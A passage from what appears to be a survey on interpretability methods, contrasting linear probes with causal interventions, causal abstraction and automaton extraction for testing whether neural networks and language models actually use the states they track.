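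On the harder versions of the task, probes explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variance in nesting depth. Removing the directions the probes found did not reduce accuracy on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention from each closing bracket to its opening bracket, accuracy fell by 97 points, whereas blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4 points. They conclude that the models use the latest open bracket, and that depth can be decoded but is not used.

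Three details weaken the conclusion about depth. First, the measure covers only closing brackets, but the training data had a maximum depth, at which the next symbol is always a closing bracket. A model could use depth to predict this without affecting the measured accuracy. Second, the probes read the output of the last layer. If the edits were made there too, they came after the attention step that finds the matching bracket. Third, removing the probes' directions from the vectors that compute this attention reduced the attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from near 1. Sharma and colleagues accept that the attention mechanism probably uses the directions.

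The third problem concerns the type of the latest open bracket. A linear probe decoded it from the final activations with perfect accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the models use the information in the attention pattern and not in these activations. But whatever attention retrieves can reach the output only through these activations, and the models almost always chose the right bracket, so the removal must have left usable information behind. If that can happen with a variable the answer plainly depends on, the null result for depth is hard to interpret.

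*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares several variables that a pretrained language model might use to continue sequences from hidden Markov models. When the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, predicting well requires evidence from a long stretch of input. A simple rule based on the latest symbol was still highly decodable, but the paper infers from its interventions that the model does not use it. The same kinds of intervention did steer the output when applied to the belief state, which makes this better evidence of disuse than a probe alone could give.

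Vision transformers trained to count objects show both mismatches seen in networks A and B. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes decoded the count accurately from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not change the prediction. Replacing the middle-layer activations did change it, although probes recovered little about the count from that layer.

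### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Many recent papers on language models report that a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. The model may still use the information that the probe decodes. Suppose a model combines evidence $e$ and common sense $c$, each +1 for yes and −1 for no, by computing $e + 2c$, and answers yes if the sum is positive. When the two conflict, the answer always matches common sense, even if a probe can decode $e$ perfectly. But if common sense favours no, the sum is −1 when the evidence favours yes and −3 when it favours no. With the usual logistic function, the probability of yes is 27 per cent for −1 and 5 per cent for −3, so the evidence always affects the probability even though it never changes the answer.

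*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trains a linear probe on trials where a language model picked the wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe recovered the right candidate 73.9 per cent of the time, where chance is about 2 per cent. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". The probe result establishes that the information is present, but showing that the model does not use it would require changing the information and finding that the model's probabilities stay the same.

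Sometimes a model begins to use decodable information only later in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that early in the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could decode whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output layer expressed it. The output layer was reading the activations along a different direction. In Pythia-1B, applying the output layer from the end of training to activations from step 1,000 raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent, although this gain depends on how the two stages are aligned.

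*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between a probe's accuracy and that of the models' own answers. Instruction-tuned models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, were given 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Their yes-or-no answers were right between 35 and 53 per cent of the time. A linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense was right at least 96.9 per cent of the time.

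One of Ding and Zhang's experiments suggests that the model does use this information, and they do not claim otherwise. They paired each question with one that swaps cause and effect, and found the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Removing this direction from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96 per cent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The output depends on this direction, but the direction need not represent the correct answer, because it captures whatever differs most between the paired questions, including their wording. Removing it was therefore bound to make the predictions more alike. LEACE, which targets the label itself, reduced the difference by only 22 per cent.

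Attempts to change the answers give no clear evidence of whether the model uses the information. Moving the activation along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but with 80 questions the experiment could not detect changes smaller than about ten points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a question the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for random replacements. But that replacement came after the last layer, so it only copies in the other question's answer and doesn't show how the model uses the evidence in the original question.

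The form of the question also matters. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between "c causes e" and "e causes c", it was right nearly every time, so information about the direction of cause can reach its output. In at least part of this test the right option was always A, so a preference for A would have raised the score. But the model chose A less than half the time when the options were yes and no, so a preference for A probably doesn't fully explain the result.

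The size of the gap is uncertain too. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question. On a more carefully controlled set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B and the probe were both always right, so there was no gap. When Ding and Zhang left two related types of question out of the probe's training data, the gap reversed on one of them, with the probe right 8.3 per cent of the time and the model still right every time.

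## Interventions as the test of whether a model uses a state

Amnesic probing removes a variable from a model's activations and checks whether the outputs get worse. Replacing one state with another is a stricter test, because the automaton predicts exactly how the outputs should change.

### Swapping one state for another

Suppose the prefix $u$ leads an automaton to state $q$ and the prefix $v$ leads it to state $q'$. A researcher runs the model on $u$, replaces its activation with the one it computes after $v$, and then feeds in a continuation. If the activation carries the state, the outputs for any continuation should match those the model gives when that continuation follows $v$. If $q = q'$, the swap should not change the outputs.

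Take the account that locks for good after three wrong passwords in a row, with w for a wrong password and r for a right one. Let $u$ be "r" and $v$ be "ww". The automaton predicts these verdicts:

| Continuation | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | open | open |
| w | open | locked |
| ww | open | locked |
| rww | open | open |
| www | locked | locked |

The account is open after both prefixes, so the swap has no visible effect until the model reads more symbols. The continuation "rww" is a useful check even though the swap should not change its answer. An edit that only pushed the network towards answering "locked" would pass on "w" and "ww" but probably fail on "rww", where the right password should reset the count.

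A recurrent network passes this test automatically if we swap its whole activation, because everything it does next depends only on that vector and the symbols still to come. It then behaves exactly as it would have after $v$. The test is informative when we swap only the part that supposedly carries the state and keep the rest from $u$.

Networks A and B from the previous section both accept strings with an even number of a's, and they show why a partial swap should be tested on many pairs of prefixes. Network A stores the parities of the a's and the b's separately, so swapping the first number always gives the verdict for $v$. Network B stores the parity of the b's and the product of the two parities. Swapping its first number gives the right verdict only if $u$ and $v$ differ in both parities or in neither, which is half of all pairs when the four combinations are equally common. A researcher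 who tried only "ab" and the empty string would wrongly conclude that this number holds the parity of the a's.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a general form of the test, which starts from a hypothesis about the steps a network takes to compute its output. For a network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis might be that it first adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation that supposedly holds the first sum with the corresponding one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

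In general, let $C$ be the hypothesised algorithm with an intermediate variable $S$, and let $L$ be the place in the network $N$ that supposedly holds $S$. The hypothesis predicts that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x) = N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$$

The left side is the algorithm's output on $x$ when $S$ has the value it would have on $x'$. The right side is the network's output on $x$ with the activation at $L$ taken from its run on $x'$. If the equation holds for every intermediate variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. When the algorithm is an automaton, $S$ is the state after a prefix, and we get the left side by running the automaton from the new state on the remaining symbols of $x$.

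Geiger and colleagues applied this to BERT after training it to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained words such as "every" and "no". One hypothesis was that BERT works out how the two object phrases relate and uses the result in its answer. They took 1,000 examples that BERT classified correctly and tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. For the object phrases, the best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence.

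Probes could read the relation between the phrases at nearly every location tested, and measuring selectivity did not change that result. Swaps worked at only a few locations. However, the swap measure favors the hypothesis because it leaves out the examples that contradict it and requires only one swap within the set of remaining examples to change the answer. Geiger and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to that set.

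*Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures approximate abstraction with a simpler score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted result. This score can be imperfect even when the network answers every input correctly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through an example in which some swaps give results that the proposed algorithm does not predict, so the algorithm does not describe the network when its variables are assigned to the swapped locations.

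The same paper proposes a way to find a suitable part of the activation, distributed alignment search. It learns a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $P$, and swaps only what lies along them:

$$h' = h_u + PP^{\top}(h_v - h_u)$$

Training adjusts $P$ until the edited runs give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. A linear probe can also supply the directions, since its weights point from activations of one state towards those of another. But an accurate probe can find directions that hardly affect the outputs, as Emneby and colleagues' most accurate regression did for belief states.

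An extracted automaton gives all the predictions in the table above, whereas a probe for "locked" implies only that the edited model should answer as if the account were locked. If the extraction grouped activations, researchers can also insert the average activation for each state into the model, as in Markovian Circuit Tracing.

### Transformers can reread the prefix

A prefix can affect a transformer's later outputs through the activations at any of its positions, not only the one at its end. Suppose a transformer finds the parity of the a's by counting them all at the last position of the input. Swapping the activation at one earlier position changes at most that position's contribution to the count, so the swap normally fails. It would also fail if the transformer stored the parity at two positions and the researcher changed only one. The model may therefore use the state even if a swap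 at one position fails.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe the problem in terms of cuts, which are sets of activations through which every difference between two inputs must pass to reach the output. If the inputs have the same length, the activations at all positions of one layer form a cut. Swapping all of them has the same effect on the output as swapping the inputs, so the intervention is guaranteed to succeed. Swapping the activation at a single position may not succeed. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and swapping either word's activation at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the model's answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

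A successful swap at one position in a middle layer is strong evidence that the model uses a state stored there, provided that the model then reads several more symbols. If the swap fails, a researcher can swap more positions at once, as Li and colleagues did in their permutation study. A researcher can also block attention from later positions to the symbols of the prefix, leaving only the position that supposedly holds the state. If the model still answers correctly and the swap now works, that position carries enough information to serve as the state. If accuracy collapses, the model was probably rereading the prefix, although the collapse could also occur because the model never encountered blocked attention in training.

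### Editing the state of a game

Some of the first interventions on a tracked state used Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs, so changing the colour of one disc predictably changes which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) edited the model's activations until a nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed. The model's predicted moves were then mostly legal on the changed board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

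Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe was enough if its labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* recounts this result and adds that patching along these directions showed that the model uses them to predict the next move. The choice of labels matters because colour, like the parity of the a's in network B, is a product of two variables: whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and which player that is.

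The Sudoku paper applies the same approach to its own model, using the probes for whether a digit is already present in a row, column or box. The researchers took 300 puzzles in which the model's next step was to place a digit in a cell. They recorded the activations before and after that step, and copied the components along the three relevant probe directions from the later activation into the earlier one. This should make the model treat the digit as already present and stop trying to place it.

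At layer 4, the score (logit) for that placement fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8, and the model's first choice changed in 99 per cent of cases. After edits at layer 3 or 4, the new first choice was a valid placement on the original board about three times in four, so the edit had not simply scrambled the activations. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions. A full state-swap test would also compare the edited model's next move with the move the model makes after actually reading the placement.

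In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied networks that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One of them, IRIS, turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. Linear probes on IRIS explained 85 per cent of the variance in the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the same probes on an untrained model did worse than a constant guess. Zhang then added a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations at layer 5 and measured how much the predictions changed. The change grew steadily with the size of the edit (correlations of at least 0.96), and Zhang concluded that the model uses these directions.

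That conclusion is weakly supported, because larger edits along almost any direction that affects the output would change the predictions more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and does not test whether moving the ball inside the model moves it in the predicted frame. Edits to the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as edits to the ball's, which Zhang attributes to greater reliance on the paddle. But the edits had equal length in activation space, so they may not correspond to equal movements on the screen. The probed variables are also visible in the current frame, so a better test of state tracking would use the ball's direction of travel, which a single frame does not show.

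### A transformer that writes down its states

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* contains both causal and observational evidence about the same models. The main task is to track the state of an automaton with 60 states. Each state and each input symbol is one of the 60 even permutations of five objects. A GPT-2-style transformer reads a list of symbols and then writes out the state after each one.

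The causal evidence comes from patching. The researchers take a prompt whose next state is $q$ and another whose next state is $q'$, and replace the output of one component in the first run with its output in the second. They measure the effect as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(q') - P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q) - P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ is the probability after it. The largest effects came from feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. The first MLP mattered at the position of the current symbol, and the last few MLPs mattered at the position of the latest written state. Individual attention heads had little effect.

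A patch can have a large effect on this scale without changing the model's answer. If a patch raises the probability of $q'$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers that of $q$ from 0.99 to 0.98, the effect is about 50, yet the model still writes $q$. Patching therefore shows which components matter, but not that replacing their outputs swaps one state for another.

The observational evidence concerns single neurons. There are 3,600 combinations of a previous state and a symbol, and 60 lead to each next state. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation in every combination by how strongly its output promotes the correct next state. They then compared the 60 combinations with the highest products with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned a neuron to a state if the overlap (F1 score) was at least 0.2. A random selection would average 0.017. In the last MLP, 90.0 per cent of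 the neurons were assigned to a state, and nearly 15.5 per cent matched one perfectly.

Part of this match comes from the procedure, because the multiplication uses the correct transitions. A neuron that was equally active in all 3,600 combinations but promoted only one state would get a perfect score without responding to the state, because its 60 highest products would be exactly the combinations that lead to that state. Another measurement in the paper avoids this problem by ranking the neurons by activation alone. On average, 79.7 per cent of the most active neurons at a step belonged to the correct state, but the most active neurons included only 25.3 per cent of that state's neurons.

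A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by switching off one state's neurons, switching on another's, and checking whether the model writes the state that the automaton predicts. The paper instead blocks attention to certain positions and measures whether probes can still decode the input or the next state. Those experiments trace how information flows inside the model, but they don't test how it affects the output.

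The clearest evidence that the model uses the written state comes from editing the text. Replacing the latest written state with a false one reduced accuracy on the next state to 0.017, while false states earlier in the list made almost no difference. In this automaton, a given symbol never takes two different states to the same next state, so a model that updates correctly from a false state will always give a wrong answer. The drop in accuracy would therefore be expected if the model updates from the latest written state, but the paper does not report how often the model wrote the state that follows from the false one.

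Training on texts with false states raised accuracy under this edit to 0.896. The model computes the true previous state at the position before the latest written state, and the false state is then written in its place. Blocking the last layer's attention to that position made the next state almost undecodable in the retrained model but made little difference in the original. The retrained model apparently recovers the state from its own activations when the text is wrong.

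*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) switches one state for another in transformers trained on a finite-state task. Each activation in these transformers is a sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list. The automaton had many more states than the network had neurons, yet distinct codes came to represent distinct states. Activating the code for another state made the network behave as though it were in that state. Extraction and intervention both use these codes, so a researcher does not have to guess where one state's region ends. But these networks were trained to use codes, and an ordinary transformer may not store its states so separately.

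### Edits that activate unused parts of a network

An edited activation may be unlike anything the network computes on a real input, in which case its effect is weak evidence about normal operation. Swapping whole activations limits this risk because each one comes from a real run. Swapping part of an activation, inserting an average or moving far along a direction can produce combinations that never occur on real inputs.

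*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how a partial swap can succeed for the wrong reason. The swapped direction combines two others: one that varies with the state but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that can affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

For example, let a network store three numbers. The first two are both +1 in state Even and −1 in state Odd, and the third is always 0. The output is the first number plus four times the third, and the network accepts if the output is positive. The table shows what happens when a researcher edits a run in state Odd using a run in state Even:

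| What the researcher swaps | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Second number | (−1, +1, 0) | −1 |
| Third number | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Equal mixture of the second and third | (−1, 0, +1) | +3 |
| Whole activation | (+1, +1, 0) | +1 |

Editing a mixture of two numbers inside the network flips its output, although editing either number alone does not. The edit moves information from a number that the output ignores into one that is always zero in normal operation. The network normally computes its output from a third number, which the edit never touches.

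Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute this diagnosis in a reply. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how the researchers trained and tested their directions. The toy network shows the mechanism is possible, so the disagreement is mainly about how to recognise it in a trained model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a partial check by proving that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In the example, the mixture raises the output by 4 and the whole activation raises it by only 2, so the remainder must lower it by 2. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation without isolating the state any better.

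This happens often. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of distributed alignment search is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards ever larger effects. When they trained directions in the last layer to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. This fits Wu and colleagues' criticism of training methods.

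Comparing a learned swap with a whole swap at the same location does not always reveal the problem. If the output used twice the third number instead of four times, both swaps would give +1. Inspecting the edited activation would still reveal it, because the third number is 1 there and 0 for every real input.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

No single linear direction in network B carries the parity of the a's, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can isolate it. If the two stored numbers are $s$ and $t$, a researcher can rewrite them as $(st, s)$, swap $st$ and convert back. The network then gives the right verdict for every pair and every continuation. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the search can use any invertible map.

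The idea behind the result is roughly this:

1. If a network never gives two inputs the same activation, the activation identifies the input.
2. A sufficiently complex map can therefore turn part of the activation into any variable that the algorithm computes from that input.
3. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network when the swaps use values from real inputs.

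Sutter and colleagues' experiments produced near-perfect matches even without the last condition. The task was to read a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and supply the other name. With nonlinear maps, an algorithm for it reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. It also aligned with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned.

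Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it would rule out the correct description of network B. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but admit they cannot formally justify the preference. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the problem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that under loose enough rules almost any physical system implements a given finite automaton. Geiger and colleagues let the definition of implementation depend on which maps are allowed, and suggest judging the choice of maps by generalisation and prediction.

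Testing whether a map generalises exposes some empty matches. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. An ordinary split of the data is not enough, since their maps worked on unseen examples when the names were not kept separate. For an automaton, a researcher could fit the map on short prefixes and test it on much longer ones.

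Testing continuations makes a false match even harder. Step 3 requires only an activation that leads to one output, but a swapped state has to give the right output after every continuation. A random recurrent network that cannot track parity may have no activation that does this, in which case no map can produce one. This protection is weaker for a network that does track parity, because a complex map could insert the activation of another prefix with the desired state.

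### What observation leaves open

The recurrent network described earlier stores two copies of the parity but computes its output from only one. A second network could be identical except that it uses the other copy. The two networks would have the same activations and outputs on every string. A probe would therefore have the same accuracy on both, and any extraction method would return the same automaton, whether it uses activations, outputs or both. But changing one copy would reverse the output only in the network that uses that copy.

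So a probe and an extracted automaton, even together, cannot show which part of an activation a network uses. Finding that out requires an intervention or a direct analysis of the weights, which in this case would show that the output layer does not use one copy.

The broader claim that a recurrent network uses the state somewhere in the vector it carries from one symbol to the next needs no intervention. If the network classifies long strings correctly, that vector must distinguish the states that matter for those strings. An accurate automaton with high fidelity to the network on long strings is therefore evidence for the claim. The same inference fails for a transformer because it can reread the prefix.

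## Language models whose states are not known in advance

A researcher who trains a network on a toy language can compare the network with the correct automaton. Nobody has the correct automaton for a pretrained language model, so automaton extraction and linear probing each need a substitute for it.

### What each method needs

A probe needs a candidate variable and a label for every position, but it scales well. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains a separate probe at each layer for every state predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false at a given point in a plan. Thirty predicates allow about a billion combinations, each a different state, but thirty probes per layer cover them all. The labels are easy to obtain because the rules of the planning problem determine them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry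 In-Context* has the same advantage because its sequences come from known processes. It fits a separate regression to each sequence, using 1,000 of the 5,000 positions. For an agent that works on real computer systems, somebody has to write a simulator or label the positions by hand.

Extraction needs no candidate variable, but it needs a small alphabet, a choice of output, and either many queries or long records of behaviour. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which aims to verify language models, uses the model's whole vocabulary of many thousands of tokens as the alphabet. Other researchers have made extraction easier by restricting the text or replacing it with a few types of event.

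Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, constrained what GPT-2 could generate and used queries to learn a probabilistic automaton from the model. The constraint gives some symbols a probability of exactly zero, so they had to redefine when two prefixes are equivalent. Tokenizers also complicate the method, because one symbol of the task may take several tokens.

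Merging prefixes whose predictions are similar but not identical causes a further problem, because similarity isn't transitive and so doesn't divide prefixes into distinct states. The predictions after prefix A may be close to those after B, and those after B close to those after C, while those after A and C are too far apart to merge. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) examines what different definitions of similarity and equivalence imply for learning automata from language models.

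*Taxi* (2026) sorts the steps of AI agents that check code for vulnerabilities into 29 types of behaviour. Knowing the current behaviour reduces the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous behaviour reduces it by at most another 0.02 bits. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) takes milliseconds to build compact machines from records of agents' behaviour, and uses them to predict next steps and failures. These machines record which event directly follows which. In the usual version of this design, the latest event is the state, so a third failed login leads to the same state as the first, and the machine can't represent an account that locks after three failures. Such machines can be useful for monitoring, but they describe an agent's behaviour, not its activations.

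### A login protocol in Qwen2.5-1.5B

An August 2026 experiment used a probe on a small protocol hidden in the kind of text that agents read. The protocol lets a user read at any time but write only after logging in. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count to zero. The minimal automaton has six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, and logged out with zero, one or two failures.

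The experimenter generated about 4,000 fake agent sessions, with tool calls, results and irrelevant turns, and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The sessions never mention the current state. For example, the third failed login locks the account but prints the same error as the first two, so the lock can be detected only by counting the failures. The model read the sessions but took no actions, and a linear probe predicted the state from the model's activations after each event. No session appeared in both the training and the test data.

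At some positions, the number of events of each type is enough to identify the state. For example, an account with three failed logins and no other events is locked. At other positions the order also matters, because whether a user is logged in after one login and one logout depends on which came last. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Predictor | All positions | Positions where order decides |
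|---|---|---|
| Always the most common state | 20 | not reported |
| Words of the transcript and their counts | 76.9 | 53 |
| Best possible method that ignores order | not reported | 60.4 |
| Probe on the activations | 88.6 | 80.8 |

The probe therefore extracts something about order from the activations. It is less clear how much of the automaton this represents, because the transcript baseline also ignores order. A predictor given the last few events in order could use whether a login or a logout came last, which is enough to determine the state at many positions where a tally fails. The experiment doesn't include such a baseline, so part of the probe's advantage may come from information about recent events and not from a state that the model has kept up to date.

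Other controls were more thorough. The same analysis scored much lower on an untrained model, and the score fell with depth. The experimenter also trained a probe on random labels that depended only on the transcript's wording. It did well in the early layers, which suggested that high accuracy there came partly from memorising templates. The experimenter therefore used layer 18 for the later analyses, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

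The probe identified "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96 per cent of the time, but "two failures" only 70 per cent, mostly because it misclassified that state as "locked". When the experimenter limited the choice to these two states, at positions where order determines which is correct, the probe was right 50.8 per cent of the time, which is near chance. Accuracy was not meaningfully better at any layer. On a second set of sessions that began by stating the rules, accuracy was 56 per cent.

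The confusion also depended on how long ago the last failure was. The probe's accuracy on "two failures" was 82 per cent immediately after the failed attempt, 34 per cent after two to four irrelevant turns, and 10 per cent after five to eight. Its accuracy on "locked" rose from 59 to as high as 96 per cent as irrelevant turns accumulated. The experimenter concluded that the model becomes more certain of the lock as time passes.

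A simpler explanation is that the probe learned how the sessions were built. A locked account stays locked for the rest of the session unless a rule is broken, but an account with two failures may soon have another login attempt. Long gaps would be more common with locked accounts. A probe that couldn't decode the count could therefore still do fairly well by predicting "locked" after a long gap. Shuffling the labels among positions with the same gap would show how much accuracy the gap alone can produce.

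The count also appears to be more readable in some places than in others. Immediately after a failure, the probe predicted "two failures" in 82 per cent of the cases where that was correct and in at most 41 per cent of those where the account was locked. It therefore distinguished the two states to some extent, perhaps by the number of error messages in the transcript.

### The split-half check

When a probe gives the wrong state, the model may have encoded the wrong state, or the activations may not contain anything the probe can read. Accuracy is the same in both cases. The probe's confidence doesn't distinguish them either, since in the login experiment it was 79 to 93 per cent when the probe was wrong.

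The split-half check trains two new probes on separate halves of the training sessions and compares their predictions at the positions where the original probe was wrong. If the model has miscounted and encodes "locked" after two failures, both new probes should predict "locked". If the activations don't separate the states, each probe's predictions depend on chance patterns in its own training data, and the two will often disagree.

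The new probes agreed on 34 per cent of the original probe's errors. The highest agreement for any pair of states was 62 per cent. Two probes that chose independently between the same two states, with the same probabilities, would agree at least half the time. The overall figure is lower, so the answers must have ranged over more than two states, or the probes must have favoured different states. Either way, the result is evidence against a stable, linearly readable miscount as the cause of most of the errors.

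The check is easy and worth running, but agreement can be misleading. Two probes that had both learned to predict "locked" after a long gap would agree even if the model had counted correctly. The experiment's results suggest that this could happen, since the probe nearly always misclassified "two failures" after five to eight irrelevant turns. Those errors are too regular to be random, and breaking down agreement by gap length would show whether they form a separate group. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because each new probe has only half the data and may miss a weak signal.

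The experimenter went further and claimed that the model does not store the count at all. A failed linear probe can't establish this. The model may leave the error messages at their own positions and count them only when the next login attempt makes the number relevant. The sessions did not require an answer about the lock at the positions the probe read.

The experiment also had no causal test. The experimenter planned to tempt the model with a forbidden write and see whether the probe predicted the violation, but didn't run this test. Even a successful prediction would have shown only that the probe's reading and the action were correlated.

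A failure to count to three would be unsurprising in a model this small, and it would be weak evidence about larger models. Because the count resets on logout, it belongs to the second of the four tiers in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Without the reset, the count would only rise and stop at three, which would put it in the first and easiest tier. Open pretrained models, including two versions of Olmo 3 7B, did noticeably worse on the second tier than on the first, while frontier models handled it well.

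### What queries could have added

The login protocol is small enough for L\*, the query-learning algorithm. The five symbols of the alphabet could be a read, a write, a successful login, a failed login and a logout. The output could be the model's answer to "Has the user broken a rule?" With six states, L\*'s table would have 31 rows. Five continuations are enough to separate the states: the empty string, a write, and one, two or three failed logins. Filling the table would therefore take at most 155 membership queries, and the search for counterexamples would add more.

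*L\*LM* (2024) describes a way to put such questions to a language model. A grammar lets the model write freely but forces it to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The paper uses the model as a source of knowledge about a task, but the same method would work for studying the model itself, provided the model answered without writing anything first. A model that writes out a count before answering doesn't need to keep one in its activations.

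If the model's answers never distinguished two failures from a lock, the two prefixes would have the same row and L\* would merge them. If the answers did distinguish them, the count would be affecting the output even though the probe failed to find it. A sixth symbol for an irrelevant turn could test for the drift, since such a turn should leave every state unchanged. If enough irrelevant turns moved the model from "two failures" to "locked", the extracted automaton would contain that path. If the answers varied with the wording, L\* would add spurious states, because it treats every difference in answers as a difference in state.

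Extraction from answers would not show whether the model had the state ready before the question, or whether it uses the same information when it acts. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found a gap between answering and acting. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B a small file system in which background events toggle the locks on files without announcing the new value. Whether a file is locked depends on its starting value, any lock or unlock commands, and whether the number of toggles is odd or even. The agent has to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone.

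When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. Giving the model an accurate table of the locks did not reproduce this improvement. The model's answer to "Is this file currently locked?" and its choice of action also depended on different parts of the prompt, so an automaton built from its answers could be correct and still predict its actions badly. An automaton used to support a claim about actions should output actions, such as whether the agent tries to write.

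### State assembled when the question comes

In a study published in May 2026, Tang and colleagues found direct support for the idea that a language model may compute a state only when asked. The model read texts about objects moving in and out of boxes. Probes at the last word before the answer could recover the contents of the box in question, but mostly not the whole arrangement. This result alone doesn't show whether the model had tracked the contents of each box as it read the text.

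To test that, they trained probes at the box number in each operation, where the model could store an updated record of that box's contents. On CodeLlama-13B, these probes were 88 per cent accurate for objects that the text mentioned. But most of those objects are not in the box in question, so a probe can score well by predicting "absent". The probes detected only 29 per cent of the objects that were present, and only 13 per cent of their "present" predictions were correct. At the last word before the answer, when the relevant box had been identified, these figures rose to 63 and 57 per cent.

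Probes for the box's earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, which they should have done if the model had applied the operations one by one in successive layers after the question. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel. Li and colleagues instead found that models fine-tuned on reshuffles merge neighbouring steps. Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own texts name every object outright, so a model can retrieve objects without working through the steps.

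The strongest evidence concerns how the model tracks the removal of objects from boxes. Probes at both the object's name and the box number could detect that an object had been removed, and those at the box number were more accurate. When Tang and colleagues erased the probes' directions at the object's name, in the earlier layers, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number didn't have this effect. Information identifying both the object and the right box was decodable, but the model used a cruder signal that marked only the object as removed.

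If so, removing an object from any box should stop the model from listing it anywhere. The original texts could not be used to test this, because each object occurred only once and was removed only from the box that held it. Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which the two rules give different answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the mark then brought it back.

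| New text | CodeLlama-13B, left out | Restored | Llama-3.1-70B, left out | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Same kind of object in two boxes, one removed | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
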